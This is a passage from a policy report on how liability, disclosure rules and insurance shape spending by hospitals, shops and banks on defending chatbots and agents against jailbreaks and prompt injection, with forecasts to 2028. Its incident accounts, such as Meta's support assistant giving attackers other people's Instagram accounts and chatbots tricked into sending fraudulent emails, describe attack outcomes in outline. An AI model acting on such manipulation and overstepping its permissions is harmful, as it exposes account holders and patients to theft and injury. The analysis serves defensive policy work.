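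Most shops and small businesses outside health care have no comparable duties, which is often reasonable. If someone jailbreaks a shoe shop's chatbot into writing something rude, hardly anyone is worse off, and a compulsory penetration test could cost the shop more than all the attacks it ever suffers. The case for a rule is stronger when the chatbot can issue refunds or look up customers' addresses, because then other people may bear the loss.

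Rules based on a product's purpose can also miss changes in what it can do. A hospital might buy a chatbot to answer questions about parking, later connect it to the appointment system, and then let it read patients' records to remind them about blood tests. Each change would increase the damage an attacker could do. Unless the chatbot became a medical device, the hospital would not need an American regulator's approval for any of these changes.

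## Liability, disclosure and insurance

Governments can also push deployers to defend their AI without telling them how. Liability makes deployers pay for harm, and disclosure rules make them tell others about attacks. Insurance can have a similar effect because it replaces a possible large loss with a yearly premium that depends on the deployer's defences. All three can cover shops' chatbots and hospitals' administrative tools, which security rules mostly don't.

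In the earlier worked example, if the hospital also had to pay for the $4 million that patients and others could lose, it would raise its security spending from $43,000 to $121,000 without anyone having to tell it what to buy.

### Cash-machine fraud in the United States and Britain

American banks had to refund withdrawals that customers said they had not made, unless the bank could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in these three countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. British banks had insisted that their systems were secure, but later admitted an error rate of one in 34,000, or about 30,000 errors in a billion transactions.

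American banks spent less on security than European banks but suffered much less fraud. Anderson attributes this to more effective spending. If so, liability can improve security without increasing the budget, because a bank that has to refund losses will look for the cheapest way to prevent them. A small budget may even be a sign of good incentives.

Refunds can invite false claims, but these cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, according to *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson's earlier paper on cash machines. A more serious objection is that the comparison covers only a few countries, which also differed in other ways.

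Moore, in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, looked for the same pattern in crimes reported to the FBI. In 2023, victims reported losing $628 million to crimes for which banks and other intermediaries usually pay, such as card fraud. They reported $11.5 billion for crimes whose victims usually pay, such as fake invoices and investment scams. (The categories listed in the second group add up to only $9.7 billion, but the gap is still huge.)

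However, the two groups differ in more than liability. The victim of an investment scam sends the money willingly, which makes the crime harder for a bank to spot. The data are also very incomplete. They include only $59.6 million of ransomware losses for 2023, about half of what Scripps Health lost in a single attack.

Moore argues that the law should place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if someone else is more to blame. For a hospital's chatbot, the liable party would be the hospital if the chatbot had excessive permissions, and the developer if the model was too easy to jailbreak.

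### The card-payment liability shift of 2015

Before October 2015, the bank that issued an American payment card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in a shop. The card networks then made the shop pay if the card had a chip and the shop had no terminal that could read it. The chip creates a new code for each payment, so a copied code is almost useless. The networks had announced the change three or four years in advance, and petrol stations had until 2020.

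| Measure | 2015 | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places accepting Visa chip cards | 392,000 | 3.7 million (2019) | Visa (2019) |
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion (2016) | Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* |
| Remote card fraud, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion (2016) | Gerdes and colleagues |
| Counterfeit debit fraud per $10,000 spent in person, networks that usually require a PIN | $3.20 | $1.70 (2021) | Kansas City Fed |
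| The same, on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks | $9.00 | $9.10 (2021) | Kansas City Fed |

Shops adopted the terminals quickly, and the early results looked excellent. Visa reported that between September 2015 and March 2019, counterfeit fraud fell by 87% at shops that had finished upgrading and by 62% at all shops. Visa had an interest in showing that its rule worked, but the timing makes it likely that the rule caused much of the change.

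In the later debit-card figures, counterfeit fraud on the largest networks fell until 2017 but then returned to its old level. Criminals had found that they could damage a counterfeit card's chip so that the terminal read the magnetic stripe instead.

The rule also encouraged shops to buy only the defence it specified. In 2015, fraud accounted for $3.99 of every $10,000 in in-person payments and cash withdrawals made with a PIN, compared with $12.78 for in-person payments made without one. But the largest American networks let customers sign instead of entering a PIN, and in 2018 they stopped requiring signatures. Fraud with lost or stolen debit cards on these networks almost tripled between 2015 and 2021.

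Some fraud seems to have moved online. Between 2015 and 2016, remote fraud rose by more than in-person fraud fell, so total card fraud increased, but people were also shopping online more. In *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, Hayashi (2025) calculated remote debit fraud as a share of remote spending. On the largest networks, this share rose faster in the two years before the shift than in the two years after. She suggests that criminals had little reason to move online while in-person fraud remained fairly easy.

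A liability rule for chatbots would be harder to write than one for card payments. Anyone can check whether a shop has a chip terminal, but no standard device stops jailbreaks. The nearest equivalent might be a rule about permissions. For example, a contract could make a hospital pay for forged prescriptions if it had given its chatbot access to the prescribing system against the vendor's instructions.

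### How courts treat deployers

Courts have been unwilling to let companies blame their chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$812, including costs, because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

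American courts considered several related cases in 2025, mostly against companies that build AI:

- A federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI over her son's suicide, and accepted that its chatbot app could count as a product for some of her claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.
- A federal judge in California let job applicants over 40 bring a collective claim of age discrimination against Workday, a vendor whose software employers use to screen applications.
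- A Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI, partly because the journalist who received the false statement from ChatGPT had seen warnings and did not believe it.

Some statutes also bar defendants from blaming the AI itself. Since 2024, Utah has not let companies avoid liability under its consumer protection laws by saying that their AI made the offending statement. A California law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

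None of these rulings concerned a manipulated system. If a prompt injection made a hospital's chatbot recommend a dangerous drug, the hospital could blame the attacker. In American negligence law, that defence often depends on whether the hospital should have foreseen the attack. Published experiments such as Lee and colleagues' make it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

European law will be clearer about manufacturers' liability. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software as a product. Courts will take account of cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether software is defective. If a defect and a hacker together cause an injury, the hacker's involvement will not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. These rules mainly affect developers and vendors, although a hospital that substantially modifies a product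 can become liable as its manufacturer.

Holding the deployer liable makes less sense when the person complaining is the attacker. In 2023 a user got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The dealer did not hand over the car, and it is hard to see why a court should have forced it to. A patient could similarly jailbreak a hospital's chatbot and then claim to have trusted its advice. Logs would help the hospital expose such a claim, just as a bank's records can expose a false claim about a withdrawal.

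Too much liability is also a danger. A hospital compensates the patients its chatbot harms but gets little reward for those it helps, so it might withdraw a chatbot that does more good than harm. At the moment, contracts that limit compensation create the opposite risk of too little liability.

### Breach notification and identity theft

By 2018, every American state had a law requiring organisations to tell people when their personal data was stolen. Supporters expected the warnings to help customers protect themselves, for example by blocking new loans in their name. They also expected companies to improve their security to avoid the expense and embarrassment of a breach.

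The states adopted their laws at different times, so researchers could estimate the effect. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used reports of identity theft from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced it by 6.1%. An earlier draft gave 5.7%, with a 95% range of 1.7% to 9.8%. *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that a still earlier version, with data only to 2007, found a fall of 2%. The true effect was probably small and could be well below 6%.

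It is also unclear what the percentage measures. The published abstract describes it as a fall in identity theft caused by data breaches, but the draft's calculations use all reported identity theft. If breaches cause at most 35% of known cases, as reported in the abstract, a 6.1% fall in the total would mean a fall of at least 17% in cases caused by breaches. That would be a large effect for warnings that few people act on. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, for example, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring they were offered.

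Later studies disagree about whether the laws work. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in the later misuse of data. A duty to report makes breaches look more common, which could hide a real improvement, but it explains the misuse finding less easily.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) suggests that the effect of these laws on identity theft depends on what they require. Basic notification reduced reports of identity theft by about 3–5%, while requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced them by about 10%. In states that made companies announce even breaches they considered low-risk, reports rose by about 5%, possibly because people who get too many warnings about harmless breaches stop reading them.

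There is little evidence that customers punish careless companies. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied the American retailer Home Depot, which disclosed in 2014 that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. They compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's, a rival chain, within three miles with 114 that did not, reasoning that angry customers could switch only if a rival was nearby. They found no sign of lost sales at the stores near a Lowe's.

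The estimate for sales is imprecise, with a 95% range from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%. The estimate for customer visits is more useful, because it rules out a fall of more than about 5%. Patients would probably be even slower to leave a hospital, since people who need emergency care rarely choose a hospital by its chatbot.

### Whether deployers must report attacks on AI

A deployer's duty to report an attack depends mostly on what the attack did. If a prompt injection makes a hospital's agent email patient records to a stranger, American privacy law requires the hospital to notify the patients. An EU hospital would normally have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours. If the injection makes a chatbot recommend thalidomide without leaking data, these rules would not normally apply.

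The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the provider and the authorities. A jailbreak that led to such harm would count, but a near miss would not. The proposed delay to the high-risk rules is now law. The deadline for most of the listed sensitive uses is 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

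The EU did not postpone the duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot, and it took effect in August 2026 (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Customers can't learn from this disclosure whether anyone has manipulated the chatbot.

AI developers face more pressure to report incidents than deployers such as hospitals and shops, which attract much less scrutiny. California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. OpenAI has even filed a serious-incident report that the EU's AI Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). By November, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

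Disclosing attacks on medical chatbots could be more useful than disclosing data breaches. A patient who learns the next day that a chatbot gave her false advice about a drug can stop taking it, whereas the victim of a data breach cannot get her data back. Reports would also show how often people attack deployed chatbots, which is what a hospital most needs to know when setting its security budget. But if hospitals had to report every harmless attack, regulators would soon stop reading the reports. Kesari's results suggest that deployers should send reports to a regulator and warn patients only when the risk is serious.

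### Insurance and moral hazard

Insurance can weaken security through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, mentions that firms may simply accept the risk of cyberattacks and insure themselves against liability.

Suppose the hospital with a potential loss of $1 million buys full insurance at a price that doesn't depend on its defences. Spending more on security would save it nothing, so it spends nothing on security. Its expected loss stays at $200,000, and the insurer has to charge at least that much. If the insurer could observe the defences and adjust the price, the hospital would spend $43,000 on security and reduce the expected loss to $63,000. Insurance and security together would cost it about $106,000, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit.

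Insurers can also make the hospital bear part of the loss. If it bore half, it would spend about $25,000 on security, which is better than nothing but well below $43,000. The other common method is to require specific controls before selling a policy.

For years, cyber insurers did little to tie premiums to security. Sasha Romanosky, Lillian Ablon and others reviewed American cyber insurance policies in 2019 and found that many used a simple flat rate, while only the more sophisticated ones took account of security controls. Ransomware then made cyber policies expensive for insurers. The rating agency Fitch calculated that claims on standalone cyber policies equalled 73% of premiums in 2020, up from an average of 42% over the previous five years. Insurers raised prices sharply and began to require controls such as multi-factor authentication and secure backups.

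Some evidence suggests that such controls help. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Clients that hardened their computers, by switching off unnecessary functions and tightening settings, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Clients with multi-factor authentication were only 1.4 times less likely to have one, and it helped only if they used it for all important access.

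These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the controls, because a company that hardens its computers is likely to be careful in other ways too. They also don't show that insurers' demands caused the improvement, since many of the companies might have adopted the controls anyway.

Insurers also have to trust what their customers tell them. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics company's policy, saying that the company had falsely claimed to use multi-factor authentication throughout its systems. The company, which had already suffered a ransomware attack, agreed to give up the policy. Checking a customer's claims only after an attack can save the insurer money, but it does nothing to prevent the attack.

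The evidence for moral hazard is also limited. In 2023 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found no compelling evidence that insured victims of ransomware were much more likely than uninsured ones to pay the ransom. This is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because victims decide whether to pay after an attack, whereas the main worry is that insured organisations will do less to prevent one.

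### AI exclusions and dedicated AI policies

Some insurers would prefer not to cover AI at all. Since January 2026, American insurers have had the option of adding standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI to their general liability policies. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, wrote these clauses. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a much broader exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including those that protect company directors.

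Jailbreaks are difficult to insure against because the same attack can hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will almost never get more than 25. But if all the hospitals use the same chatbot and one jailbreak works against them all, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of 1,000 claims at once. The average number of claims is the same in both cases, but 1,000 claims at once could bankrupt the insurer.

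An exclusion gives a hospital more reason to prevent attacks, because it has to bear its own losses. The exclusion can also leave an injured patient without compensation if the hospital cannot afford to pay.

Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, and the policy can pay for losses if the model later performs much worse than expected, for example if its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. But a jailbreak that causes one disastrous conversation would barely change the model's average accuracy.

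The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, comes closer to what is needed. Its AIUC-1 standard, launched in 2025, requires outside testing against attacks such as jailbreaks, and the company uses the results to help arrange insurance. This gives a deployer that fails the tests a reason to improve. But insurers have hardly any data on prompt injection, compared with decades of data on hospital fires, so setting a fair price will be hard until they have seen more claims.

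### Detecting harm, tracing it and paying for it

Liability makes a deployer pay for harm to others only if the victims notice the harm, can trace it to the deployer and can collect the money. Suppose patients and others notice half of the $4 million of harm in the worked example, and can trace half of what they notice. Even if the hospital can pay in full, it will pay for only $1 million of that harm, so it will spend about $69,000 on security instead of $121,000. If better logs made all the noticed harm traceable, it would spend about $90,000.

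A disclosure rule can work even if the deployer has no money and the victim can't prove who was at fault. But it relies on the deployer to detect the attack, and a duty to report what it finds gives the deployer a reason not to look. The rule therefore works better if deployers must also keep logs and check them. Insurance can pay for losses when the deployer has too little money, but insurers need to know what caused past losses before they can reward good defences.

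The table shows how these conditions apply to four attacks.

| Attack | Would someone notice? | Could they trace the cause? | Who could pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's chatbot issues false refunds | Yes, when the shop checks its accounts | Usually, from payment records | The shop bears its own loss |
| Hospital's agent leaks patient records | Often, but perhaps months later | Yes, with good logs | The hospital or its cyber insurer |
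| Chatbot recommends a dangerous drug | The patient may blame her illness | Only if someone kept the conversation | The hospital, vendor or insurer, unless a contract or exclusion prevents it |
| Scribe records the wrong dose | Perhaps only after an injury | With difficulty, since a doctor approved the note | The doctor's or hospital's malpractice insurer |

A shop already has a good reason to prevent false refunds, because it loses the money itself. Deployers have the least reason to prevent bad medical advice, because the patient bears most of the harm and may never learn that anyone tampered with the chatbot.

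## How deployers are likely to handle jailbreaks

The history of ransomware in hospitals suggests a forecast for AI. The argument goes like this:

1. Hospitals spent little on security, and much of the harm from attacks fell on patients and on other hospitals.
2. Organisations that deploy AI have similar incentives.
3. Spending on security rose where a rule or a loss reached someone who could do something about the problem.
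4. So most deployers will do little about jailbreaks until a rule or a loss reaches them.

The claim about hospitals is roughly right, but their security budgets had grown by 2023. Also, if attacks typically cost as much as the one on Scripps Health, hospitals themselves bore most of the measured cost. Their underinvestment may therefore have been too small to support the argument.

It is harder to say whether AI deployers have similar incentives, because jailbreaks and prompt injections differ from ransomware in several ways.

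### Differences that favour less spending

Someone who manipulates a chatbot's answers often succeeds only if nobody notices, whereas a ransomware gang has to tell its victim about the attack to get paid, so it leaves a message on the screen.

An organisation that sees no attacks will struggle to justify a budget for stopping them. Suppose the hospital in the earlier worked example, which could lose $1 million, judges the danger only by the attacks it notices. If it notices half of them, it will spend about $25,000 on security instead of $43,000. If it notices one in ten, it will spend nothing.

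A developer can also improve the defences of all its customers at once. About two months before the WannaCry ransomware attack, Microsoft released an update that would have stopped it, but each British hospital had to install the update, and many had not. When a developer adds a filter to a model that it runs on its own computers, a hospital using the model doesn't have to do anything. In June 2026, for example, the security company Mindgard said it could get ChatGPT to produce violent and sexualised images. OpenAI added safeguards for everyone, though Mindgard then found other ways round them, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026).

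Deployers can reasonably spend less on defence when jailbreaks are fixed centrally. But central fixes can also make them complacent, like the companies in the early surveys that relied on their cloud provider without asking what protection it provided.

Unlike a ransomware gang, which passwords are supposed to keep out, a jailbreaker may be the deployer's own user, because a public chatbot has to talk to strangers. If a user jailbreaks the chatbot to get a rude poem, the deployer loses very little and has no strong reason to prevent it.

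However, some users harm other people through the deployer's system. Inti De Ceukelaire, who works for the bug bounty company Intigriti, found customer-service chatbots that he could trick into sending fraudulent emails to other people from the deployer's own address (Heaton, 2026, *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*). Anyone who fell for such an email would bear most of the loss, so this is an externality, much like the harm to patients from ransomware.

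Users are less of a threat when the deployer can identify them. A nurse who jailbreaks a hospital's tool risks her job, and a bank can close a customer's account, whereas ransomware gangs often work from countries that will not prosecute them. For a tool that only staff can use, most of the remaining danger comes from instructions hidden in documents the tool reads.

No product stops every jailbreak, so a finance director may reasonably hesitate to pay for a filter that the next one could get past. Hospitals can't prevent every ransomware attack either, but good backups can let them restore their computers without paying a ransom. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is narrow permissions, which limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

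A deployer that relies on narrow permissions could be well protected on a tiny budget. But a support bot that cannot change accounts cannot help a customer who is locked out, so managers will be tempted to give it more access.

### Differences that favour more spending

Many deployers are already giving AI more access. Hospitals use agents for billing and scheduling, and increasingly for help with decisions about patients, according to KFF's *What Should Health Care Do About AI’s Lack of Guardrails?* (2026).

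When an agent can reach records or payments, a successful attack costs the deployer itself more. IBM puts the average cost of a healthcare data breach in 2026 at $6.64 million (Diaz, 2026, *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average*). With the other numbers from the worked example, a hospital that could lose this much should spend something on extra defence once the chance of an attempted attack exceeds 1.5% a year. At 10%, it should spend about $32,000. If its chatbot could do at most $50,000 of damage, extra spending would not be worthwhile even if one attack a year were certain.

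IBM's average includes breaches with many different causes, and a leak of ten records by an agent would probably cost far less. Still, the calculation shows that the right budget depends heavily on what the agent can access.

Deployers of AI can also do more to protect themselves than hospitals could when criminals attacked the billing supplier Change Healthcare. The hospitals could not have prevented that attack, but any hospital that deploys an AI agent can decide what the agent is allowed to do.

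Deployers can also lose their supplier because of a jailbreak. In June 2026 the US government restricted who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. According to *Anthropic Pulls Claude Fable and Mythos AI Models After Feds Claim Jailbreak* (Reed, 2026), Anthropic could comply only by shutting both models down completely. Deployers that used them lost access over a weekend, however well they had defended their own systems. This gives a deployer a reason to keep a second model ready, but not to spend more on preventing jailbreaks.

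Deployers will probably spend less on defending chatbots that only talk than the comparison with ransomware suggests, because successful attacks are easy to miss and often cost the deployer nothing. They will probably spend more than it suggests on defending agents that can move money or open records.

### How companies reacted to publicised incidents

The argument also depends on the claim that a rule or a loss makes organisations act. Shops bought chip-card terminals after the liability rules changed, and device makers must now satisfy Section 524B before selling a new product. Fewer examples involve AI, and the clearest is Meta.

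In March 2026 Meta launched an AI support assistant that could fix problems with customers' accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Attackers told the assistant they were locked out of Instagram accounts that belonged to other people, and it gave them access. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that at the end of May, hackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images.

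Meta issued an emergency patch that weekend. It also disabled the assistant, removed the faulty code and cancelled password-reset links, according to a breach notice quoted in techyes' *Meta ai support chatbot exploit instagram accounts*. On the Monday a spokesman said Meta had already fixed the problem, but the next day more users reported losing their accounts.

So a company that is being publicly embarrassed can act within days. It is less clear how long Meta took to notice the attacks. They had been going on for months, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026), but Krebs on Security reported that word began to spread on the messaging service Telegram only on 31 May. If Malwarebytes is right, Meta acted only after the attackers vandalised accounts that journalists were bound to notice. Some of the hackers were trying to sell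 the accounts they stole, and if they had all done so quietly, the thefts might have gone on much longer.

Meta also had the advantage of controlling both the assistant and the account system, so it could turn off the assistant and repair the account system without asking anybody. A hospital with a similar problem might have to wait for its vendor, which might have to wait for the developer.

In another case, Amazon and eBay acted against children's chatbot toys made by other companies. Safety tests had found that the toys' safeguards broke down in conversations lasting 20 to 30 minutes, and a coalition pressed both marketplaces to respond. Amazon removed most of the toys and began requiring brands to get approval, while eBay announced a worldwide ban (Brinsa, in *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled*). For a toy maker, this works much like a mandate enforced by denying market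 access, although no government was involved. It did less for families who already owned a toy. The coalition had asked both companies to warn earlier buyers and offer refunds, but neither company mentioned this in its public statement.

Some deployers can avoid a loss without improving their chatbot. In June 2026, a car dealer revoked its chatbot's offer to buy back a car (Hughes, 2026, *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*). This was an ordinary error, not an attack, but a deployer that can cancel its chatbot's promises has less reason to defend it. Cancelling may be getting harder, though. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for their chatbots' invented answers.

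Other companies pay researchers to report flaws in their products before an attack happens. De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 from such companies in a few weekends. This is evidence against the claim that deployers do nothing until they suffer a loss. However, these companies had already decided to spend money on security, so they may not be typical.

All these examples come from press coverage and blogs, which rarely mention a company that suffered an attack and carried on as before. They are good evidence that publicity can get a particular flaw fixed, but weak evidence that other companies then check their own chatbots. The forecast depends mainly on those other companies, because most deployers will never be in the news. Hospital budgets did not surge even after the attack on Change Healthcare, which everyone in the industry had heard of.

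A regulator can apply the lesson of one case to other companies. Utah's newer rules require outside testing of systems that start new treatments, including those of companies not involved in the Doctronic case.

### Security budgets in late 2026

If deployers were preparing for jailbreaks before a rule or a loss forced them to, their budgets might show it. Two recent surveys seem to disagree about whether security budgets are growing.

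The research firm IANS interviewed 500 American security executives for its 2026 report. Median budget growth was flat, and 55% had kept their budget unchanged or cut it (Muncaster, 2026, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*). By contrast, 87% of the 100 security chiefs surveyed in *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026) expected spending to rise. One of the main reasons they gave was that their companies' own use of AI had created more places to attack.

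Both surveys could be right, because IANS reported mostly on budgets for 2026, while Zhang and Colby asked about plans for 2027, and only at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Zhang and Colby also work for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in security companies and would benefit from a spending boom. In *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027* (Alspach, 2026), Gary Brickhouse, security chief at the consultancy GuidePoint, describes a similar delay. He thinks many organisations are not yet providing extra money to protect their AI, but may do so once they understand how they will use it.

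Even if budgets grow, much of the money may not go to defending AI against attack. In the IANS survey, 69% of executives named AI as a priority for new money, but this can include AI tools for security staff. Zhang and Colby found that automating security teams' work got the most votes as the top priority for 2027, although some teams put protecting their own AI first. Large companies have raised planned spending on monitoring how employees use AI and on models that detect vulnerabilities, according to The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*, but neither would stop a customer from jailbreaking a chatbot.

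Deployers mostly protect AI with what they already have. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu surveyed more than 300 security professionals, who relied most often on general-purpose tools and processes. They relied less on features built in by AI and cloud providers, less still on controls their own organisations had built, and least on products designed specifically for AI (Zeltser, 2026, *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report*).

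This could be sensible, since ordinary access controls can enforce narrow permissions. But dedicated controls were rarest for the parts that make agents work, such as the login details an agent uses and the material it reads. Respondents named both among their greatest worries, so they seem to know about the problem without having solved it.

A deployer may have nobody responsible for dealing with jailbreaks. One in eight respondents said that several leaders shared accountability for AI security and none had the main responsibility. The same proportion said that their organisation had not yet decided who was accountable. Respondents in the undecided group were about twice as likely as those whose security chief was in charge to report no dedicated control for any part of their AI, although the group was small.

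SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* reports on a survey by NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI agents. In the survey, 38% of organisations relied on access control to manage agents' permissions, while 19% tested their systems by attacking them. A quarter had no controls specific to AI. Only 16% checked their AI supply chain, which suggests that few buyers demand evidence of security from their vendors.

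Organisations seem to be further ahead in planning their defences than in building them. In a 2026 survey of 1,042 professionals published by the security company Check Point, 77% said their organisation had made at least moderate changes to its security strategy because of AI. Just 26% thought their systems were ready for AI or needed only minor changes, according to TechInformed.

### Published forecasts that disagree

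The consultancy Gartner expects deployers to do much more to secure their AI. In March Gartner (2026) predicted that over half of large companies would use "AI security platforms" by 2028, partly to deal with prompt injection. In August Gartner (2026) forecast that worldwide spending on securing AI would grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028.

If this is right, spending will nearly triple in two years, but from a low level. Gartner's category for securing AI applications accounts for $508 million of the 2026 total. If only 100,000 organisations in the world had AI applications to protect, that would be about $5,000 each. Another $433 million is for controlling how AI is used.

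A few thousand rich companies could also account for most of the growth in total spending. Gartner's prediction about platforms concerns large companies, so it could come true even if most hospitals and shops buy nothing. But the market figures probably leave out narrower permissions for AI systems, which a deployer can often set without buying anything.

Gartner also expects deployers to suffer more losses. It predicts that by 2028 a quarter of corporate security breaches will come from the misuse of AI agents, because companies have not managed the agents' permissions properly (张, 2026, *Gartner预警：2028年四分之一安全漏洞源于智能体滥用*, in Chinese). If that happens, many deployers will suffer losses within two years, and the argument from ransomware would then imply that spending will rise. The two views therefore differ more about how soon the losses will come than about how deployers respond to them.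 Gartner sells advice on these risks, so it has some interest in making them sound urgent.

Forecasts of this kind can be hard to learn from. An earlier one, Forrester's *Predictions 2026*, said that a company's use of agents would cause a public breach and lead to dismissals during the year. Meta's breach fits the first part if its support assistant counts as an agent. But with so many companies deploying agents, at least one breach was likely, so Meta's is little evidence of what a typical deployer will do.

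### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The table gives forecasts for four kinds of deployer. The last column shows, for each kind, the chance that by the end of 2028 more than half will have red-teamed their AI within the previous year or seen the results of their vendor's red-teaming. The lower figure applies if the change described in the table has not happened by mid-2028, and the higher figure if it has. All the probabilities are this reference's own judgement.

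| Deployer | Expected defence | What would change it | Observable sign | Chance that most red-team or see results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using clinician-facing tools | Approval of new tools, review by clinicians and the vendor's own safeguards | A binding rule on testing AI, or a publicised injury caused by a manipulated tool | Surveys that ask hospitals about red-teaming | 10% without the change, 40% with it |
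| Companies offering patient-facing agents | A fixed list of permitted actions, filters, and outside tests of agents that can prescribe | Several more states or large health systems refusing untested agents | Published state agreements and purchasing contracts | 35% without, 80% with |
| Banks | Limits on payments, human approval of large ones, detailed logs and some testing | Large refunds after attackers trick an agent, or supervisors demanding test results | Supervisors' reports and disclosed losses | 55% without, 80% with |
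| Small organisations with general chatbots | The product's default settings | Chatbot platforms or insurers requiring tests | New platform terms and questions on insurance forms | 3% without, 25% with |

Red-teaming is useful to forecast because researchers can ask about it in surveys, and because organisations that do it have usually thought about attackers. But it is an imperfect measure of protection. A small shop whose chatbot can only give opening hours may be right never to test it, and a bank could pass a test and still give its agent too much access.

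The two figures in each row can be combined. If *r* is the chance that the change happens, the overall chance is

*r* × (chance with the change) + (1 − *r*) × (chance without it).

For hospitals, *r* is perhaps 20%, so the overall chance is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. With *r* at 50%, the overall chance is about 58% for patient-facing companies and 68% for banks. For small organisations, with *r* at 15%, it is about 6%.

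The claim that deployers wait for a rule or a loss before testing would look wrong if most hospitals were red-teaming their tools by 2028 without any new rule or publicised injury. The claim that a publicised loss changes behaviour would look doubtful if a serious injury made headlines in 2027 and hospitals were still doing no testing a year later.

Surveys used to check the forecasts should include security practitioners as well as leaders. In a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS, 50% of security leaders said they had a formal programme for managing AI risk, but only 36% of practitioners agreed.

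Hospitals are slow to spend because their margins are thin. Only staff use clinician-facing tools, so the most likely attack is a prompt injection hidden in a document. Any harm would fall mostly on patients. No American rule specifically requires hospitals to test their AI against attacks, and the proposed HIPAA update is unlikely to change that before 2028.

Hospitals do not seem to be watching closely for attacks either. In November 2026 the security company DNSFilter reported that healthcare firms were failing to monitor the AI systems they relied on (Geller, 2026, *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools*). DNSFilter sells monitoring, but its finding agrees with HIMSS's survey from two years earlier.

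Without a new rule, the estimate is 10% rather than nearly zero because vendors may start sending test results to all their customers, and New York's annual penetration tests may come to include AI. With a new rule, the estimate is still only 40% because regulators usually give hospitals time to comply.

There are some voluntary efforts. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, plans security playbooks for health organisations (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*), but these concern the dangers of powerful models more than jailbreaks of a hospital's own tools. Since August, healthcare providers have also been able to report AI errors to the patient-safety organisation ECRI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Reports of manipulated tools would be an early sign that the threat was real.

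**Companies that offer patient-facing agents** are more likely than hospitals to test for jailbreaks, because their product is the AI itself. One story about a dangerous prescription could ruin a startup, whereas a hospital would still have patients. These companies' customers and regulators are also powerful enough to ask for evidence, as Utah now does.

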